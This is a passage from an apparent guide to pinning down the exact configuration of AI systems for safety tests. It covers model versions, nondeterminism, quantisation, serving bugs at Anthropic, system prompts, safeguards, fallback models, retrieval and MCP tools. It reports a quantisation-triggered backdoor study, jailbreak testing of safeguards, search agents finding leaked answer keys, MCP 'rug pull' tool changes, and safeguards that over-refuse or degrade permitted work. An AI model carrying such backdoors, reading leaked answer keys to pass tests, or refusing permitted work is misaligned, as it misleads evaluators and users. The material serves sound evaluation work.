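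Abraham and Bucknall describe the identifier as a content hash and found nothing as strong at the other companies they examined. They think an evaluator who records the hash can later check that the served files are bit-for-bit identical to the tested ones. That seems slightly too generous, because a user who has only the API can't recompute the hash and has to rely on the string Replicate reports. This makes the identifier a named entry in the system record, though an unusually good one. The deletion rules in Replicate's API reference also mention versions that are "overridden to use" another version. The reference doesn't explain how this works, so a tester who depends on the identifier should ask Replicate.

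The identifier doesn't cover the hardware. Somebody who sets up a deployment on Replicate chooses a version and a processor type separately, and can later change the processor without changing the version. Replicate then gives the deployment a new release number, so the record should include that number too.

Deletion is less of a worry with a Replicate model version than with a snapshot, because the owner can't delete a version if the model is public or somebody else has already run that version. The responses are easier to lose, because Replicate removes the inputs, outputs and logs of API calls after an hour by default.

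Many Replicate users don't get this protection. Replicate maintains more than 100 "official" models, including Meta's Llama 3 70B, which developers can call by name without specifying a version. Replicate's *Official models* says that these models have a "stable API", meaning that the format of inputs and outputs won't change, but also that they are always up to date with the latest version, so for the purposes of a safety claim, an official model's name is an alias.

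### Weights the tester hosts

If a model's weights are downloadable, the tester can run it on their own or rented machines. They can then hash the weights, freeze the serving software, and keep both for as long as they have hardware that runs them. No provider can suddenly retire the model or replace a filter. However, the hardware for a large model is expensive, and most of the best models aren't downloadable.

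The result applies to the tester's copy of the model, but most people use a copy hosted by a company. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI, a hosting company, discloses that it serves the model in a 4-bit number format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. A tester who wants the result to apply to a particular host has to test that host's copy.

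### Why the same weights give different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a score for every possible token at each step. Even at temperature zero, where the software is supposed to choose the highest-scoring token with no randomness, the same weights and prompt often give different answers from one run to the next.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits when they add, so the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model does billions of such additions for each token. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. Every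 later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then change too.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) why the order of additions can change between two identical requests. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. If a server runs exactly the same batch twice, it generally produces the same numbers. But a customer can't control who else is sending requests, so the answer they get can depend on how busy the server is.

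To show the effect, the researchers asked a downloadable model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

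Hardware can also affect a model's output. Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), varied the type and number of processors and the batch size, while always choosing the highest-scoring token. The accuracy of one small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models are probably more affected because they write so much before answering, which gives small differences more chances to grow. Microsoft warns customers that longer outputs are generally less repeatable, even with a fixed seed.

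Sometimes the difference is a bug. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always have chosen that token. One part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers, so they produced different results for which token had the highest probability.

### What is left to fix

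Freezing a model is useful even if its answers still vary, because the aim is to fix the configuration's *distribution* of answers rather than any single answer. This distribution is the probability of each possible answer to a given question, and repeated runs can estimate it.

Let $p$ be the probability that the pharmacy's assistant gives a dangerous answer to one particular question. If the tester asks it $n$ times, independently, and gets $k$ dangerous answers, the estimate and its standard error are

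$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Suppose $p$, the chance that a run produces a dangerous answer, is 2%. A single run will pass 98% of the time, so the tester learns almost nothing from one pass. In a hundred runs, the tester has an 87% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If the tester sees none in 300 runs, they can be about 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%.

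These calculations only make sense if every run uses the same configuration. Suppose the provider changes the model halfway through 1,000 runs, and the rate of dangerous answers rises from 1% to 9%. The tester will report about 5%, which is wrong for both versions. Randomness makes it more important to freeze the model, because the tester needs many runs and the model could change while the tester collects them.

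Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, and some models don't offer that setting, such as GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept a custom temperature. When testers can choose, it is usually better to use the product's temperature, so that they sample from the same distribution as its customers.

Pinning a snapshot doesn't completely fix the distribution of answers. At temperature zero on a hosted model, the variation comes largely from how requests are batched, which depends on other customers' traffic, so the mix of answers at 3 a.m. might differ a little from the mix at noon. Testers can spread their runs over different hours and days, which also makes them more likely to notice an intermittent fault.

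### Lower precision

Hosts often quantise a model to save memory and make it faster. A 16-bit weight might be cut to 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values before any scaling. Hosts usually check that the quantised model still does well on ordinary benchmarks, but that doesn't show that it still refuses what it should.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025), Kharinaev and colleagues used six methods to make 66 quantised variants of four models, and ran them on four safety benchmarks. Quantisation could make the models less safe, and no single method was best across all the models, benchmarks and levels of precision. Recording only "4-bit" is therefore too vague, because two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently if the hosts rounded the weights in different ways.

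Quantisation can largely undo a safety measure that depends on small changes to the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, examined "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness, the full-precision models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation. These methods change each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase such small changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the host then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost.

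Someone could also exploit this deliberately. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues trained models to behave normally at full precision but badly after a user converted them to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. Conversion raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points and, in a separate attack, the rate of refusing harmless requests by 30.1 points. An ordinary host's model is very unlikely to contain such an attack, but a safety test passed at full precision would have given no assurance to people who downloaded and converted one of these models.

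None of these experiments gives a figure that a tester could use to adjust a full-precision model's score for a quantised product, so the practical answer is to run the safety test on the quantised copy that people will use.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that serve Claude made its answers worse for some users, as Anthropic explained that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

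| Bug | Models | When | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, main fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Very unlikely tokens got a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | From 25 August, until 28 August for Opus and 2 September for Sonnet | not published |
| Token selection sometimes lost the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August, rolled back on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus | not published |

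The routing bug sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It affected few people until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent far more requests to the wrong ones. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The other two bugs caused errors such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, or a prompt that worked on one request and failed on the next.

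How often users encountered the bugs depended heavily on which platform served the model. The routing bug peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the corrupted tokens appeared only on Anthropic's own API. Two teams testing Sonnet 4 that week through different platforms could have reached different results without either making a mistake.

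A safety test would probably have missed the routing bug in its early stage. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, a run of 240 questions includes about two that go wrong, with a 15% chance of none. At 16%, it would include about 38. But the requests weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. A tester holding long conversations could therefore have had a far worse system than the average user, or a normal one, and repeating the test straight away might not have revealed which.

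Anthropic's own checks also missed the problem. The company attributes this partly to noisy evaluations and partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It published the dates of the faults only after fixing most of them. A tester who had saved the time, platform and model name for every response could then have identified the responses from the affected days and rerun those questions.

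## Fixing prompts, settings and safeguards

The faults of August and September 2025 were in the systems that run Claude's weights. In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced these complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code itself. None of them affected the API, so developers who called Opus 4.6 directly did not have the problem.

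### Three changes to Claude Code

The first change was to the default reasoning effort, which Anthropic had set to high in February. Some users then found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users could switch back, and Claude Code displayed notices about this, but most stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

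The second was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Users noticed that the model was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test had missed the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and fixed it on 10 April.

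On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

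| From | What Claude Code users of Opus 4.6 got by default |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | high effort |
| 4 March | medium effort |
| 26 March | medium effort, with reasoning lost in resumed sessions |
| 7 April | high effort, with reasoning lost in resumed sessions |
| 10 April | high effort, bug fixed |
| 16 April | high effort, with the length limit |
| 20 April | high effort, length limit removed |

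A test result for "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" from this period could therefore refer to any of at least five configurations.

It isn't surprising that the early tests missed the effect of the length limit, because small drops are hard to see. Suppose a system passes 80% of a test, and the tester uses $n$ questions before a change and $n$ different ones after it. The standard error of the difference is

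$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

With 240 questions, this is 3.7 percentage points, so a 3-point drop would look like random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester would need about 2,800 questions each time, though fewer if they used the same questions both times.

Anthropic was measuring coding quality, so the episode is not evidence that any of these changes made Claude Code more dangerous. But a safety test could miss the effect of a prompt edit in the same way. A 100-word limit might lead the pharmacy's assistant to leave out the warning at the end of an answer, and the answer would still pass a test that checked only whether the advice was correct. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the same build as the public.

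### How much a system prompt affects safety

A system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, provides direct evidence about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights, gives results for both the bare model on the API and the model in the claude.ai app with its system prompt.

| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
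|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

The single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the app, the share of responses that helped with the harm was 0.47%, about an eleventh of the 5.33% on the API. The order of the models changed too. Fable 5.1 had the lowest score of the five Claude models compared on the API, but in the app it came second of four, 0.01 points behind Fable 5.

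Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The app may also differ from the API in ways other than the prompt, although Anthropic credits the prompt's safety instructions for the difference. Still, the gap is large, and a company that read the 99.53% figure and then wrote its own system prompt for the API would have no reason to expect the same result. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards.

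Even the claude.ai figures don't quite describe the released app. Anthropic tested with a "near-final" system prompt and left out safeguards that it applies in production, such as real-time monitoring.

### Two incidents with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that replies to people on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

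xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) the company admits that somebody had circumvented it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, it posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had added outdated instructions to the model's input for about 16 hours, which made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

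Both explanations come from xAI, and neither incident provides a rate of harmful answers to compare with another system's. If the explanations are right, a safety test from the day before would still have been accurate for the model's weights but not for the product. The July incident also shows that a system record needs more than the published prompt, because other code can add text to the prompt before the model receives it.

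### Testing with safeguards off and on

Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has safeguards that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions it released in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

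In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic uses the names "Fable" and "Mythos" differently in different places, so readers can't assume that "Fable" means safeguards on and "Mythos" means safeguards off.

| Part of the system card | "Fable 5.1" | "Mythos 5.1" |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the evaluations | the model with safeguards, as the public gets it | the model with no safeguards |
| Tests of harmful requests, where they separate the names | claude.ai with a system prompt, without additional production safeguards | the API with no system prompt |
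| Audit of fallback | all safety classifiers on, and other models can take over | all classifiers on except the cyber ones, and no other model can take over |

A reader who wants to quote a score for "Mythos 5.1" therefore has to check which of these setups produced it, because the name alone doesn't identify the setup. Anthropic states the setup each time.

The right setup depends on the claim:

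| Claim | Setup |
|---|---|
| The model can't help with a dangerous task | Safeguards off, using a version of the model with little or no training to refuse |
| The model itself declines dangerous requests | Safeguards off, with the system prompt stated |
| Users of the product rarely get harmful answers | Everything as it is in the product |
| The safeguards withstand an attacker | Safeguards on, with the attacker's skill, effort and budget stated |

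OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises matching the test to the attacker in the claim. A test with simple prompts doesn't support a claim about expert attackers, only a narrower one. The Fable 5.1 card gives a good example of stating the testers' effort. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. That result supports a claim about attackers who make roughly that much effort, but it is little evidence about an attacker who has a year.

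OpenAI ran its main tests of disallowed content for GPT-6 Astra "without system-level safeguards" to check the model's underlying behaviour (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, also left out the production safeguards. In one set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't show how many of the remaining 8.5% would succeed in ChatGPT, where classifiers also screen requests.

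A tester has to run the model and filter together to find the product's failure rate. Suppose the model alone gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, and the filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.5%, but that is only correct if the failures are independent. They may not be, since a request worded to seem innocent may get past both. Depending on how much the failures overlap, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 5%.

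The setup can vary between tests in the same system card. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards under-18s with the protections for that age group switched on. It also tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

The tester's account may also affect the result. OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively. Someone who sends thousands of dangerous requests for a safety test might end up in that group, and would then be testing a stricter system than most people use.

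### When another model answers

When a safeguard flags a request, the provider may block it or pass it to a different model, which is called *fallback*. Anthropic did both with Fable 5, released in June 2026. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. The API refused them unless the tester had chosen to retry them on Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the problems this caused outside testers. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who had saved only the answers couldn't tell which model wrote them.

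Vals AI, a testing company, published Fable 5's scores with and without Opus 4.8 as a fallback for refused questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback. Without it, refusals counted as failures, and Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. On the company's overall index, the difference was only 0.22 points. Both GPQA scores are valid, but the higher one is closer to what people get in an app with fallback, and the lower one to what a developer gets without it.

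At launch, Anthropic expected fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw it on about 8% of its tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Safety tests in those fields consist largely of requests the safeguards are meant to catch, so a tester could run hundreds of them on Fable 5, record an excellent safety score, and learn almost nothing about how Fable 5 itself would have answered.

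Fallback can also make a safety score worse. If a safeguard diverts a share $b$ of requests, the overall rate of harmful answers is

$$H = (1-b)\,h_{\text{main}} + b\,h_{\text{fallback}}$$

where $h_{\text{main}}$ is the rate among the requests the main model keeps, and $h_{\text{fallback}}$ is the rate among those the other model answers. Suppose the main model alone would give harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 risky requests. A safeguard diverts 300 requests, including 15 of those 20. If it blocks them, five harmful answers remain. But if it passes them to a model that fails on 10% of them, there are 30 new failures and the total rises to 35.

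Anthropic found a mild version of this in Fable 5.1. It ran about 720 investigations with the safety classifiers on, each usually containing many simulated conversations. Opus 4.8 was the fallback for cyber requests, and Opus 5 was the fallback for biology and AI research. Scores were slightly worse on several measures because the fallback models were less well aligned. Anthropic points out that these models were also less capable of helping with anything dangerous. That defence is fair for cyberattacks, where harm depends on skill, but weaker for misleading a user, which doesn't take a very capable model. The test used fewer scenarios than Anthropic's main audit and no real tools, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the main results.

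In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. paddo also reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Users may not be able to see a safeguard. The first version of the *System Card* for Fable 5 described a safeguard that would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models and would "not be visible to the user". Two days later, Anthropic revised the card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead. A tester could have logged the fallback, but with the earlier safeguard they might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

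### What to store and log

As with the rest of the record, the tester should save the settings that the system actually used. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, after finding a misconfiguration in its earlier runs. The following steps cover the parts of a configuration that this section has described:

1. Save the full *rendered prompt*, the exact text that goes to the model after the software has filled in dates, user details and retrieved passages. Use the hash of the template in the system identifier, so that a date in the prompt doesn't change it, and keep the rendered text with each test item.
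2. Send the effort level with every request, and save it. If the tester leaves it out, the provider's default applies, and Claude Code's default changed twice in five weeks.
3. Write down the context rules, meaning what the software removes from a long or resumed conversation and when. Some test conversations should trigger these rules. Anyone who tested Claude Code without an hour's break would have missed the caching bug.
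4. Record each safeguard's version and whether it was on, or mark the entry as unknown. Do the same for any text that the provider may add to the prompt.
5. Record the routing rules, including which model takes over after a flag and whether the original model later returns to the conversation.
6. For every item, log the model requested, the model that answered, and any block or fallback. If the software keeps fallback events in a separate file, save that file too.

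Suppose the pharmacy repeats its 240-question test, and the provider now labels each response with the model that produced it. Refusals still count as failures.

| Who answered | Questions | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-3 | 221 | 218 | 98.6% |
| Heron-2, as fallback | 7 | 5 | 71.4% |
| Nobody, because the provider's filter blocked the question | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole assistant | 240 | 223 | 92.9% |

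The pharmacy can report 92.9% for its assistant. Only five of the 17 failures were bad answers, and two of those came from a model the pharmacy didn't choose. The pharmacy shouldn't report 98.6% as Heron-3's score on the test, because Heron-3 didn't answer the 19 questions that the filter flagged, and those were probably among the riskiest. To learn how Heron-3 handles them, the pharmacy would have to ask the provider for a test with the filter off.

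## Fixing the retrieval corpus and the tools

The pharmacy can't see inside its provider's filter, but it owns its leaflets and can hash every one. However, the assistant gives the model only a few passages for each question, and the software that selects them has its own versions, so the hashes alone don't establish which text the model received.

### How retrieval chooses what the model reads

Retrieval software does most of its work before any customer asks anything. It splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software stores these lists in an index, which lets it find similar ones quickly. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a list $q$ as well, and the software scores each passage's list $d$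 against it, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

It ranks the passages by score and inserts the top few into the prompt, with an instruction such as "answer from these leaflets".

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Splitting | The version of the code that extracts and splits the text, the passage length and the overlap |
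| Embedding | The embedding model's snapshot |
| Index | Its type and settings, and a digest of the finished index |
| Ranking | The number of passages, any filter or minimum score, and the snapshot of any second model that reorders them |
| Insertion | The template, the order of the passages and the rule for shortening them |

The index needs its own digest because somebody can update the documents and forget to rebuild the index. The corpus would then have a new digest while the assistant kept retrieving text from the old leaflets.

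Suppose a customer asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the software inserts the top three passages. The scores are invented, and bold marks the passages the model reads.

| Passage | Original set-up | One leaflet added | New embedding model, original leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen tablets, "Other medicines" | **0.83** | **0.83** | **0.69** |
| Ramipril (a blood pressure drug), "Painkillers" | **0.79** | **0.79** | 0.58 |
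| Ibuprofen tablets, "Kidney problems" | **0.74** | 0.74 | **0.61** |
| Ibuprofen tablets, "How much to take" | 0.71 | 0.71 | **0.66** |
| Ibuprofen gel, "Other medicines" | not in the corpus | **0.81** | not in the corpus |

The new leaflet about the gel displaces the kidney warning from the retrieved passages, even though the ibuprofen tablets leaflet hasn't changed. If the gel leaflet has reassuring advice about other medicines, the language model might apply it to the tablets. The new embedding model leaves the corpus's digest unchanged, but the language model now gets a passage about doses instead of the one about the customer's blood pressure drug.

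The choice of retriever can greatly affect results, even when the documents stay the same. *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test of research agents on a fixed set of documents, reports that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with an embedding model.

### Whether retrieval makes a model less safe

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) at Bloomberg tested whether the process above, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), makes a model safer than answering from memory when the documents are reputable. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from a June 2024 copy of English Wikipedia, chosen by BM25. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers.

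Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with the documents than without them. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed very low in both settings.

Harmful paragraphs explain only a little of this. An and colleagues found harmful answers in just 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when it got a safe set. Sometimes a model misused harmless information, such as by turning a paragraph about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added harmful details from memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents. Even a single document could change a model's behaviour.

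*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models without retrieval to agents that could search Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, a small Qwen model refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with web search. But it refused 82% with web search through a different agent framework, so a system record with only "web search on" isn't precise enough. With a safety reminder in the prompt, a small Llama model with Wikipedia refused 97% of the same requests, up from 86% and almost level with its 98% without retrieval. That looks better than the paper's conclusion that such reminders fail to prevent the decline.

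Yu and colleagues also argue that the decline is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. Two studies from 2026 suggest otherwise. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, saved copies of 1,405 web pages related to 320 harmful requests, so that every model saw exactly the same text. They scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help with the harm). These are averages over eight open models:

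| What the model received | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| An off-topic page, through a tool | 1.72 |
| An on-topic page that opposes the harmful act, through a tool | 2.25 |
| An on-topic page that helps with it, through a tool | 2.91 |
| All on-topic pages, through a tool | 2.66 |
| The same on-topic pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |

The off-topic pages came with the same instruction to fetch and use a page, so the instruction alone can't explain the rise. Pages of warnings also made answers more harmful, probably because they mentioned a subject on which the model could already give harmful details. When the researchers masked the subject's keywords in these pages, models went back to refusing. This finding matters to the pharmacy because drug leaflets are full of on-topic warnings.

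The effect was much smaller in most of the closed commercial models they tested. Pages of warnings raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) removed the retriever and gave chosen Wikipedia articles to five small open models. The table shows how often the models correctly answered harmful questions, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

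| Documents | Harmful questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% to 26.0% |
| One contains the answer | 41.0% to 90.7% |
| On the topic, without the answer | 4.3% to 18.8% |
| Random | 0.3% to 3.2% |

A correct answer isn't always a harmful one, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three other models judge harm separately. All five tested models were most harmful when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models were roughly as harmful as they were without documents, or less so, one was slightly more harmful, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful. This partly disagrees with Nawal and colleagues, who saw a rise in every open model. The two teams used different models, documents and instructions, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their test only once.

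When given random documents, models often declined because the documents lacked the information, without objecting to the request. A developer who tests an assistant with placeholder documents could therefore get an excellent safety score that disappears once the assistant uses the real corpus. An and colleagues saw something similar with Gemma-7B, which looked safe with retrieval partly because it was bad at using documents.

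Most of the models in these studies are small or old, and none of the studies followed a product through a corpus update. But the effect ranged from almost nothing to a thirtyfold increase depending on the model, which is a good reason to test with the real documents in place.

### When search finds the answer key

Live web search causes a further problem because many test questions are online with their answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked the sources that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. After the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This changes the score on the whole benchmark by at most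 about half a percentage point, which can still decide which model ranks first. Other sites may also hold copies.

An agent that finds a leaked answer may not have needed it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Across six medical benchmarks, they estimated that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing questions with and without leaks, and assumes the two groups are equally hard.

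Limiting search to reputable sources may not help. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, found no leaked answers to those 100 exam questions. But on a test made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked a list of websites, had another model review the transcripts for leaked answers, and checked the flagged ones by hand. Better detection later lowered one of the model's scores on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, the new check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right.

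These were tests of knowledge and research skill, so the size of the problem in safety testing is unclear. A leaked answer key could shift results in either direction, making a model look fairer on a bias test or more dangerous on a test of weapons knowledge. Blocking the sites that leak answers helps, but the tested system then has a blocklist that the product lacks, so the record should include the blocklist.

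### The four parts of a tool

Tools other than retrieval also have versions to record. The pharmacy's drug-interaction checker, for example, has four parts that can change separately.

| Part | Example of a change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Description that the model reads | "Use for any question about two medicines" becomes "use for prescription medicines" | The full text and its digest |
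| Code that runs | The program starts leaving out mild interactions | The commit or package version, and a digest |
| Permissions | The tool can now write to customers' records as well as read them | Every permission, and the account that holds it |
| Remote service | The supplier revises its database | The address, the supplier's release and the saved responses |

After the first change, the model might stop checking ibuprofen, which is sold without a prescription, even though the checker still works correctly. Ordinary maintenance can also cause failures. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changing tools, includes examples of workflows that fail after a tool changes.

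### How an approved tool can change

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect models to tools. A developer offers tools through a program called an MCP server, and can list the server in a public registry. The user's software, called the client, reads the tools' descriptions and asks the user to approve them. The model can then call the tools.

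*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP, explains that clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's whole definition again at each call. If the tool starts doing something else but keeps its name and version number, the client may never ask for approval again. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull".

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) documents changes of this kind in a census of the registry. It collected the entries for 21,643 servers in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. In 370 cases, the server's remote address had moved to a different host while its name stayed the same. A user who had approved one of these servers could send requests to a machine they had never heard of, and MCP doesn't alert clients that are already installed. Kraishan didn't contact the servers, so there is no evidence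 that any of the moves was malicious, and companies change hosts for ordinary reasons. The motive hardly matters for a safety claim, because the test covered the service at the old address.

Kraishan also found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers had changed silently, keeping the same identifier while a description or destination changed. These servers make up about one in six of all those in the registry, and the count includes harmless rewording.

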